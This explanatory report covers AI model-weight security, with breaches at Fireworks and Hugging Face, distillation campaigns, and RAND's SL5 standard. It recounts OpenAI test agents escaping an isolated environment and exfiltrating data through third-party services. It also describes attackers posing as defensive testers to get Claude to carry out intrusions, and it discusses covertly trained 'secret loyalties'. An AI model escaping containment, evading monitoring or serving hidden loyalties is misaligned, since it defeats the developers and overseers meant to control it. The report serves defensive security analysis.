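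Accounts differ on whether the intruders at Fireworks reached model weights. Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks' statement of 9 November, lists model weights among the data compromised in the second break-in. Greig, describing the same statement, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the intruders reached "partially created" models in some cases, but places this in the first break-in. The Taiwanese report mentioned earlier describes incomplete weights belonging to customers. Taken together, the reports suggest that the intruders probably reached some weights. They don't establish that anyone copied a complete, working model, and they don't name the models or their owners.

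Judging by Fireworks' business rather than the files themselves, the stolen weights were probably customers' versions of open-weight models. Fireworks specialises in adapting and serving such models, and says in a release published by one of its investors, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, that 95% of the tokens it serves come from specialised models. If so, the theft adds little to the danger of misuse, because anyone can already download the original model. The thief would gain the customer's extra training, which might be commercially valuable but would be dangerous only if the customer had trained the model for something like hacking or biology.

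Bengio and colleagues' finding that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed covered the period up to December 2025, so the Fireworks break-in does not contradict it. But people should now repeat the finding only about frontier models, since no theft of a frontier model's weights has been documented. If Fireworks confirms that the intruders copied customers' files, the broader claim that no weight theft has ever been documented will be false.

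The criminals may have had more use for the access keys than for stolen models. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and leave it with the bill. Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. Hijacking access is much easier than running a stolen model. The victim can cancel a key, but that may not matter to a gang that resells access quickly.

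### Suppliers as a way in

All three cases involved third-party software or machines. OpenAI's agents escaped through another company's package software, Cathedral went through business applications, and the second intrusion at Fireworks started at its cloud provider. Fireworks was itself a supplier, and the damage spread to its customers.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment Uber had built for the company, and read drivers' licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a store of records from customers' coding sessions. Some of the records contained passwords, which the attacker used to get further into Cursor's systems and plant a tampered extension on its marketplace. Network Security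 Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that up to 5,000 users received the extension in the 11 hours it was available. Even read-only access can therefore lead to a more serious breach.

At Notion, a workspace company, the intruders obtained transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of customers' workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular account, according to Arghire's (2026) *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion heard of the breach on 2 November and at first believed that only artificial test data was affected. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the list of stolen data was not final until 8 November. That was at least 15 days after the break-in. If intruders stole an AI company's weights from its host, the company could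 take as long to learn what was taken, and by then the thief might have passed the copy on.

A careless supplier of sales software does not endanger a company's model weights if nothing connects the software to them. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by TechRadar, concluded that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with", which is too pessimistic for weights. Suppose a company has 100 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is about 63%. If only five of the suppliers have any path to the weights, the chance that at least one of those five suffers a breach is about 5%.

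But the company can't cut that number to zero. Frontier developers that rent machines or sell access to their models through cloud providers have to trust those providers with the weights. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to maintain equivalent controls, and Uber seems to have got less than that from Fireworks. Such a requirement still depends on the partner complying. Confidential computing, if it becomes good enough, would reduce that dependence.

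### When separation fails

Infobae argues that each AI laboratory is in effect two companies, one that guards its models closely and one that pays salaries and holds meetings with the same software as any other business, and that intruders get into the second but leave the first alone. It also describes a break-in that doesn't fit this division well. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron started from a public developers' forum and got into OpenAI's internal code repository, which is hardly ordinary office software. Nobody has reported that they reached weights, but an intruder who can read the code that handles the weights is better placed to find a flaw in it, and one who can change that code has a greater advantage still.

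The other intrusions show that separation tends to fail where people have linked systems for ordinary reasons, such as installing software. OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through a service that both sides used. At Hugging Face, a machine that processed users' datasets held credentials that gave access to other systems. At Fireworks, development machines gave access to customer data.

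A barrier around weights is therefore only as good as the company's list of what crosses it. Package services, backup systems and monitoring tools are easy to leave off that list because people don't think of them as ways to reach the model. This is a reason to prefer the hardware limits of RAND's SL4 to a firewall and a policy. OpenAI has drawn a similar conclusion for its research systems, and is restricting outgoing connections and placing two independent layers of network isolation around risky work. A compromised machine, or even a whole compromised cluster, should then have hardly any way to connect to the outside.

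### Cheaper attackers

The Hacktron team had three people, took less than 72 hours and spent under $3,000 on AI. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. Those costs don't account for the researchers' skill, and reaching a code repository is easier than stealing a model, but an attacker in OC2, RAND's category for a lone professional hacker, could easily afford the same budget.

Cathedral's case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cathedral changed its target at the same time as its method. Its agents got in within 12 hours after people had failed for several days, but perhaps its researchers could also have got in through the business software. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* adds that the published details don't show how much the agents did without human help.

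OpenAI's incident is better evidence of ability, though not of cost. The company's agents found several unknown flaws, combined them with stolen credentials and kept up the attack for days, which used to require a capable team. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability with long chains of attack steps on simulated networks. OpenAI (2026) cites the institute's results as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are getting better at such operations, and argues that the Hugging Face break-in proves the ability carries over to real systems. However, OpenAI says its models used a "substantial amount" of computing to get out of the test environment, and criminals can't rent the research model that did most of the work.

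Attackers might steal a model that is good at hacking, which would help them break into the next company. A laboratory that lost such a model could therefore weaken its competitors' security as well as its own.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used it to detect the attack and had AI agents reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. Defenders also have an advantage over outsiders because they can read their own code and logs and test their systems before anyone attacks. OpenAI plans to test its research environment by having its models attack it continually.

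Attackers and defenders did not have equal access to the same tools. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards, and OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. Arranging such access before an attack takes little effort, but a small company may not think of it until it needs it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) predicts that defenders in general will need time to find and build the right tools.

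The slowest part of the response was people deciding what to do, and better tools would not have fixed that either. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but people decided to let the test run. Anthropic's monitoring noticed Cathedral only after the agents had read salaries and meeting transcripts. When an attacker needs only 12 hours, staff have little time to discuss whether an alert is serious. Companies may have to let automated systems cut off access before anyone investigates, which will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

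AI does less to weaken the protection that weights get from their size. The thief in the earlier example needed 125 days to copy out a compressed model at 1 gigabyte a day, with a 28% chance of finishing undiscovered, and breaking in faster wouldn't shorten the copying. Agents could shorten it by finding more ways out, as OpenAI's did when they sent data through public websites and other people's accounts. With ten routes at 1 gigabyte a day each, the copy would take 12.5 days. If the daily chance of discovery stayed at 1%, the thief would have an 88% chance of success. But if each route carried its own independent 1% risk, the chance would be 28% again, because ten times the exposure each day would cancel out the shorter time. A company that monitors each route separately can therefore remove much of the benefit of using several, if it knows about all of them.

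## Getting the capability without stealing the weights

The size of a weight file slows a thief down, but people can sometimes get much the same capability without stealing it. They can train their own model on a better model's answers, wait for a comparable open-weight model, learn how a model was built and build a similar one, or open an account and get around the safeguards. A developer could also misuse its own model. The easier these alternatives are, the less harm weight security prevents.

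### Learning from a model's answers

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of extracting Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the operators focused on software engineering, long tasks and agentic reasoning. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

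This is distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects to competitors using false accounts to distill Claude. The post accuses three other Chinese companies of generating a total of 16 million exchanges with Claude.

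The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a limit on heavy users would have missed most of them. A cap on outgoing data would not have helped either. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the whole campaign produced about 130 gigabytes of text, or 2.9 gigabytes a day. The service with 100 million users in the earlier example sends out about 1,000 times that much each day.

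Distillation originally meant something more exact. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learned to match all of these probabilities. If *x* is the text so far, the student's training minimises

$$-\sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\,\log p_S(v \mid x)$$

where *v* runs over all possible tokens, and *p_T* and *p_S* are the teacher's and student's probabilities. A customer normally sees only the token the teacher chose. If the teacher gave three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, one answer shows one of the words and none of the probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Each answer teaches the student less than the full probabilities would, which helps explain why distillers want millions of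 them.

The student learns how the teacher behaves on the kinds of request the distiller sends, but it does not receive the teacher's weights and may learn little about other subjects. If the developer's filters block questions about biological weapons, the distiller gets no answers on that subject to train the student on. The student may still learn general skills that are useful for harm. For example, a model that learns to write and debug software also becomes better at hacking.

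Anthropic warned senators that companies often release distilled models with weak safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in its congressional testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, that distillation worsens the cyber risks from advanced models. The forum's members include companies that also have commercial reasons for wanting to stop distillation.

### How much distillation helps

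In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said DeepSeek had drawn on a dozen American models and Moonshot on 18.

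The companies allegedly hid their traffic by spreading it across accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that in some prompts the companies asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning steps its developer keeps hidden. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

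Some writers doubt that distillation is so central. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from a frontier model are an efficient way to start teaching a student model to reason, but doubts that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary, because Chinese suppliers would meet the demand for training data, and that independent laboratories would suffer most. Access records of who asked what don't show how much the answers improved the finished model. Measuring that would take an experiment, such as training the same model with and without the answers, which only the accused companies could run on their own models.

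Distillation doesn't turn a small group into a frontier laboratory. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The American agencies say the lower figure also leaves out the cost of distilled data. Even if distilled data helped, DeepSeek still needed a great deal of computing power and a capable engineering team.

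A distiller also remains the developer's customer, which weakens distillation as an argument against guarding weights. The developer can watch for distillation, block requests on certain subjects and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to a thief who has the weights. Anthropic, for example, reported the Alibaba campaign five days after it ended.

Detection can harm honest customers, though. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that honest customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. If developers closed suspicious accounts instead, customers could at least appeal. Suppose 25,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers.

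The law offers limited help because current export controls don't cover distillation. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former American export official, told Fortune (2026). (An API lets other software query the model.) The White House promised in April to share information about attacks and help companies coordinate, but Lawfare found its planned measures underwhelming. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, though Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make this harder than it should be.

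Criminals would usually lack the means to train a competitive model, so distillation damages a country's lead more directly than it helps them. But if a company distils a model and then publishes the result, criminals can use it without training their own.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from American models, including Fable 5, which CyberScoop describes as Anthropic's most advanced commercially available model. If so, some of Fable 5's ability is now in a file that anyone can download, although nobody stole Anthropic's weights. Users can remove the refusals from such a model, as earlier experiments on other open-weight models showed.

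Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. On these estimates, perfect weight security would delay public access to a given level of ability by months, unless open-weight developers fall further behind or stop publishing.

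Distillation may be one reason the gap is so short, but closing accounts at American companies would not necessarily widen it for long. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so other developers no longer need Claude or GPT. They may prefer an open teacher because they can modify it and record its full probabilities, which a closed service rarely provides.

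Publishing a model helps defenders too. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, another of the firms in the advisory.

### Whether a few months are worth the cost

How much harm a few months' delay prevents depends on when the harm would occur. Suppose a theft makes a dangerous model public on its release date, and an equally capable open-weight model appears *L* months later. The theft then accounts for the harm done in those *L* months, since anyone could use the open-weight model afterwards.

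The table shows this as a share of all the harm over three years, under two invented patterns. In one column the harm continues at a steady rate, and in the other it halves every six months as defences improve.

| Lag | Steady harm | Harm that halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11% | 38% |
| 7 months | 19% | 56% |
| 12 months | 33% | 76% |

With a four-month lag, theft is a small part of the problem if defences don't improve, but more than a third of the harm occurs within those four months if they improve quickly.

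Hacking is probably closer to the second pattern. A developer can give early access to a new model to trusted defenders, who can use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But four months won't be enough for everyone, since some people leave known flaws unfixed for years, as in the LastPass breach.

A delay of a few months matters less for defences that take years to build, such as stocks of medical equipment against a pandemic. Four months would hardly change how well prepared a country was, though postponing the danger would still have some value in itself.

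An average lag is also a poor guide to the most dangerous models. Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3's successor before publishing it, and other developers may hold back a model that looks too dangerous. If they do, the public could wait much longer than four months for an open model with the same abilities. A thief who posted a closed model online would make its abilities public regardless of what these developers decided.

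The lag could also widen if governments restricted the publication of dangerous models or Chinese companies ran short of computing power. A lag measured between public releases leaves out the models that developers keep to themselves, including some of their best, so a thief inside a laboratory might gain a longer lead than Epoch estimates.

The case against paying for delay is that the spending and the restrictions on staff never end. After keeping one model secret for four months, a company has to protect the next one too. This objection is weaker because the same buildings, hardware and procedures protect each new model, so the company does not pay for them all again. But if the lag fell to a few weeks, the strictest measures would be hard to justify, and the money might do more good helping hospitals and power companies defend themselves.

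Security can also slow research. If strict controls cut a developer's rate of progress by a fifth while its competitors kept their old pace, a four-month lead would disappear in 20 months. That would be a serious loss for someone concerned with national advantage. It matters less for preventing misuse, because when a dangerous model becomes public depends on the open-weight developers, and a slower leader gives them less to copy.

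Inexpensive measures are therefore easy to justify for any dangerous model without a public equivalent, even if they help for only a few months. The most expensive measures make sense for models that open-weight developers are unlikely to match soon. But a company has to build its defences before it knows how long a model will stay ahead.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A rival can also catch up by learning how the leader builds its models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that laboratories with little computing power are unlikely to discover new techniques faster than those with more, and discusses copying the leaders' innovations as another way to keep up. Some of these innovations are public, and others leak.

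RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights covers ways to design and train a model, improve it afterwards, and get better and cheaper answers from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory that missed two years of such progress would need eight times as much computing power to reach the same result.

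Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are small and exist in many places. A 200-word explanation takes up a little over a kilobyte, less than a billionth of the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but an idea may be in code, documents, slides and messages, and researchers still know it when they leave the office.

Even a very valuable idea can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is one of the most important ideas in the field, but participants in RAND's workshop said an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to pass on, though it may be worth less.

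The study's list of attack vectors includes looking over someone's shoulder, which would be little help in stealing a huge file. The experts rated some routes, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems, as feasible even for amateurs. They also worried that an internal coding assistant with broad access could reveal one team's secrets to another.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At lower security levels, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, nobody is allowed to work across the most sensitive compartments, and staff face limits on travel and may live on site. Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules would probably disrupt their work more than locking up the weights would.

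Stolen know-how, however, takes much longer than stolen weights to turn into a weapon. A thief who has a training method, or documents like Ding's, still needs data, engineers and a lot of computing power. A terrorist group could therefore do little with a better way to train a frontier model, but a rival laboratory could use it in every later model, so a state might value the method more than the weights.

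Cheap techniques for improving an existing model are an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that methods such as fine-tuning or better prompting could let a small team get more capability from an open-weight model without training one from scratch. If such a technique leaked, it would help people who could not use a stolen training method.

Developers that guard their ideas still need to guard their weights, because an expert can learn some of a developer's techniques by examining its model. RAND therefore treats protecting weights as the starting point for protecting insights. But the public record already contains clearer cases of lost know-how, such as those involving Linwei Ding's documents and OpenAI's internal forum, than of lost frontier weights.

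### Misuse through an ordinary account

Many attackers don't need a copy of the model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

The group divided its attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public.

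No improvement in weight security would have prevented this, since the attackers never accessed the weights. Someone who can do serious harm for the price of a subscription has little reason to spend millions of dollars stealing them. In the earlier formula, the campaign counts towards *r*, the share of harm that gets past the safeguards without a theft.

But Anthropic could respond because the model was running on its own machines. It noticed the campaign, investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. It could also use its findings to recognise similar attacks. It would have had none of these options against a stolen copy.

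The group's choice of tool is also weak evidence against theft. Spies who had a comparable model of their own would have had less reason to use an American company's service, where the company could watch them. But they may have preferred the convenience, and other parts of the same government might have had a model that the group did not.

### When the owner is the danger

All of this assumes that the developer wants to prevent misuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar questioned that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that people who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, a small group may no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

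The report describes three ways AI could help someone stage a coup. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help in a coup, such as weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking. None of these requires stealing the weights, because the people involved already control the model.

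Keeping outsiders from stealing a model's weights does not reduce the risk that its owner will misuse it. If there were a 5% chance that the owner would use the model to cause harm of size *H*, expected harm could not fall below 0.05*H*, even if theft were impossible and customer safeguards were perfect. The 5% is invented, and nobody has a sound way to estimate the real probability.

Tight security could increase the danger of misuse by insiders. A company that gives only 20 people access to its most capable model has fewer potential thieves, but also fewer people who might notice an executive using it to gain power. Secrecy rules could deter those who noticed from telling anyone. If a government ran a similarly restricted project for national security, courts and legislators might struggle to learn what the model was doing.

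Publishing the weights would end the owner's monopoly but give any criminal or hostile state the same model without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues instead recommend sharing the model's abilities among several independent institutions, agreeing on rules for its use, and checking models for secret loyalties. An institution can use and test a model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy. The developer could then cut off its access, so the arrangement would need some legal protection.

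They also recommend strong information security, because someone needs access to the model's training to plant a secret loyalty, or to an unrestricted version to use the model without safeguards. Two-person approval and permanent records make both kinds of access harder to get. These controls restrain a chief executive only if they apply to the chief executive too and people outside the company can read the records.

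## The plan for Security Level 5 and the time it needs

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the RAND level meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. A company can introduce two-person approval and permanent records fairly quickly, but to withstand such operations it also needs special buildings, chips and staff checks, some of which take years to prepare. In March 2025 a group of security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force to start on the slow parts early.

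The task force is a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. It wants to give laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch within six months of deciding to. It does not want them to adopt SL5 immediately. By March 2026 its technical group had 100 people, including security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed, though neither necessarily endorses the result.

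### What the draft standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in ten families. Each control is based on an entry in a catalogue by NIST, the American standards agency, and most add something that SL5 needs. This version, 0.1, covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, so the full standard will be much longer. Version 0.1 is also uneven, since ten controls mainly refer companies to NIST's existing advice on suppliers.

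Like RAND's original description of SL5, the draft puts a laboratory's most sensitive work on an isolated network. That network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read a protected model's weights. Training, fine-tuning and inference happen there. Each enclave stays in one facility and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so engineers can't write a few lines and try them out there. Engineers and AI models can experiment more freely on the rest of the network, where the models may design and run their own experiments in confined environments.

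Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The cap is supposed to hold even if an undetected intruder has defeated every other defence. Like Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, it works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. The draft gives no figure for the cap, but suggests ways to send out less data if the cap is low. An enclave could delete the model's reasoning text and send out only the answer, or send a short experiment plan for a weaker model outside to carry out.

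The buildings follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Wireless devices are forbidden, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Machines that process the weights sit in shielded cabinets, which must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of 10 billion.

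Only staff at the highest of five sensitivity levels can enter these areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. They complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, attend interviews, undergo new checks every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Thiergart and her co-authors doubt that this is enough. A private employer can't check everything a government can, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors its staff. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify the building, but leaves open whether that gives any meaningful assurance.

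### Why it starts with buildings and chips

A chip's security features have to be in the design before the manufacturer finalises it. A laboratory that wants a feature in 2028 must therefore persuade the chipmaker well in advance.

Buildings pose a similar problem. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based partly on interviews with 21 experts, concludes that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the outset than to retrofit, and that retrofitting is sometimes impossible. Companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, so each year without a standard leaves more of them to rebuild or replace. A site in the wrong country may be impossible to fix. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments in overseas sites could create dependencies that are "costly or impossible to reverse".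 It is also easier to choose the right equipment than to replace it later, and WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to find out where equipment was made before they buy it.

SL3, RAND's level for defending against criminal gangs and insiders, is much quicker to reach than SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that a company could introduce in six to 12 months. That is six times as many as in the SL5 draft, but more controls don't necessarily take longer. A company can change its software rules within a year, but it may not be able to build a shielded data centre or get a new chip designed in that time.

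### A data centre for finished models

In August 2026 RAND also published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for an SL5 facility that the researchers say "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The facility would only run finished models. It would split the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods, proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires.

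In 2024, RAND called SL5 out of reach mainly because of the difficulty of serving customers over the internet. The design avoids much of that difficulty by giving up convenience, with limited connections, fixed software and strict rules on who can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not present it as a way to run a popular chatbot.

Running a finished model is easier to secure because the machines do much the same calculation for every request. Engineers can choose one small set of software, check it thoroughly and remove everything else. A facility with 1,000 users also sends out about 100,000 times less text than a service with 100 million, so it can set a much lower cap on outgoing data.

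Training is messier because researchers keep changing the code and the system regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. It adds that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle the volume of data that training chips exchange, and that stopping a run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.

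Under RAND's design, a developer has to train the model somewhere else first, and a state could copy it there before it reached the secure facility. Moving the model therefore helps only if nobody has stolen it yet and the company removes or protects its other copies. The design also has not been built, so nobody has shown that such a facility would keep out a leading state. RAND recommends detailed design work and a prototype as the next steps.

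| Design | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it allows | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 controls | Criminal gangs and insiders | Normal work with restricted access to the weights | Six to 12 months |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | The most advanced states | Running finished models for a limited group | Work can begin now; no completion date |
| SL5 draft standard | Leading states' top-priority operations | Training, research and internal use | An option by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months |

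### Chips that can protect a model

SL5 depends heavily on confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof that a machine is running the expected code. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that a model's owner can check this proof remotely before sending the weights.

Businesses are already adopting confidential computing. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations had it in production and 57% were running pilots. Nvidia's new Rubin systems extend encryption across a whole rack of processors. In a white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat both users' data and model weights as assets the same approach can protect. Customers who pay for privacy may therefore help fund better protection for weights.

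But commercial products are not designed to withstand the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. If an attacker compromises that processor, the AI chip can't protect itself. The standard requires AI chips to enforce these protections on their own. Rubin's encryption may meet the standard's separate requirement for encrypted links between chips, but that would not satisfy this one.

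Suppliers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use fairly cheap equipment to defeat confidential computing on mainstream Intel and AMD processors. Guards and locked rooms make such attacks harder, but they do little against an employee or supplier who is allowed in. AI chips may have similar problems. IAPS thinks they are probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and that independent researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret.

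Another weakness is that a chip may approve each operation separately without checking what a series of them does, so a compromised computer could combine permitted operations to leak the weights. Thiergart and her co-authors describe two possible remedies. The chip could accept only an approved sequence of operations, or the laboratory could merge small operations into larger ones that it has checked. The second doesn't require the chipmaker's help but is more work for the laboratory.

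### Suppliers

Laboratories have limited power to demand better chips, because only a few companies make the hardware they need. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this as one of the main gaps in AI data-centre security. For some equipment, a laboratory can protect itself by using more than one supplier. For example, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different companies on every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. A laboratory can't easily do the same with its main AI chips.

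Data centres also depend on some components made in China, which a hostile state could alter before delivery. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, and that laboratories would need other controls to compensate. The American government has a Trusted Foundry programme for sensitive chips, but a private company can use it only as a government contractor.

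### Training across several sites

The cap on outgoing data makes it hard for a laboratory to spread training across several data centres. During training, each site computes a gradient, a set of proposed changes to the weights, and the sites combine their gradients. A gradient usually contains one change per weight, so it is about as large as the model. A cap that stops a thief from sending out the model therefore also stops a site from sending out its gradient. Under RAND's suggested SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month, a 2-terabyte gradient would take 40 months to send.

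The draft therefore requires people to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. As a speculative example, it suggests that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange gradients once a day. A 90-day run would then have about 90 exchanges, whereas chips at one site may combine their results many thousands of times. Researchers might find a method that works with so few exchanges, because a site doing reinforcement learning can spend much of its time generating attempts at tasks. If they don't, the laboratory has to fit the whole run into one facility.

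Compression could make a gradient small enough to send more often. However, the same kind of progress could help a thief.

### Slower research

Thiergart said that separating knowledge as strictly as government programmes do would reduce laboratories' productivity too much, and that frontier engineers would not move to the desert to work beside a data centre. To accommodate the engineers, the draft allows offices in places such as San Francisco to connect to the isolated network if they meet the same building rules. It also permits quick experiments outside the enclaves.

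Researchers would still lose their usual access to the internet. New data, code and papers would wait in a separate area while software checked them for content designed to sabotage a model and people reviewed what it flagged. These checks would cause delays, and they might miss the attacks that most worry the laboratory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, no available method reliably detects such content when it is made by a sophisticated attacker.

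Nobody knows how much these rules would slow research, because no one has published a trial in which a frontier team worked under them. A laboratory could run a small trial without finished SL5 buildings. It could ask one team to work for a month with signed code, no internet access and a simulated cap, then compare its progress with that of a similar team.

### Competition and cost

Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That would be a large government programme, but IAPS notes that American companies plan to spend hundreds of billions a year, mostly on AI data centres. The industry could probably afford the facilities, but it would be harder to get one company to pay for them when its competitors don't.

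Nevo gives two reasons to think that companies will spend too little on security. They suffer only part of the harm if a hostile state steals or tampers with their models, and a company that invests heavily on its own may fall behind. As examples, he cites commitments published at the time, in which Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI promised no specific security measures for a comparable model.

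The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked joint investment by government and companies sixth in importance among possible security projects. They ranked confidential computing and the tamper-resistant module for weights high for importance, but neither was among the six projects they considered most cost-effective. Those six were mostly cheaper work, such as shared guidance, better specifications for security tests and plans for responding to incidents. A company with a limited budget could reasonably do this work first, though it would not be enough to stop a leading state.

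### Where laboratories stand

The most specific public estimate of laboratories' security levels comes from Thiergart's talk in May 2025. She thought most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. She called this her own estimate and noted that companies don't publish their levels. She also said that some researchers' laptops still held weights, which SL2 does not allow.

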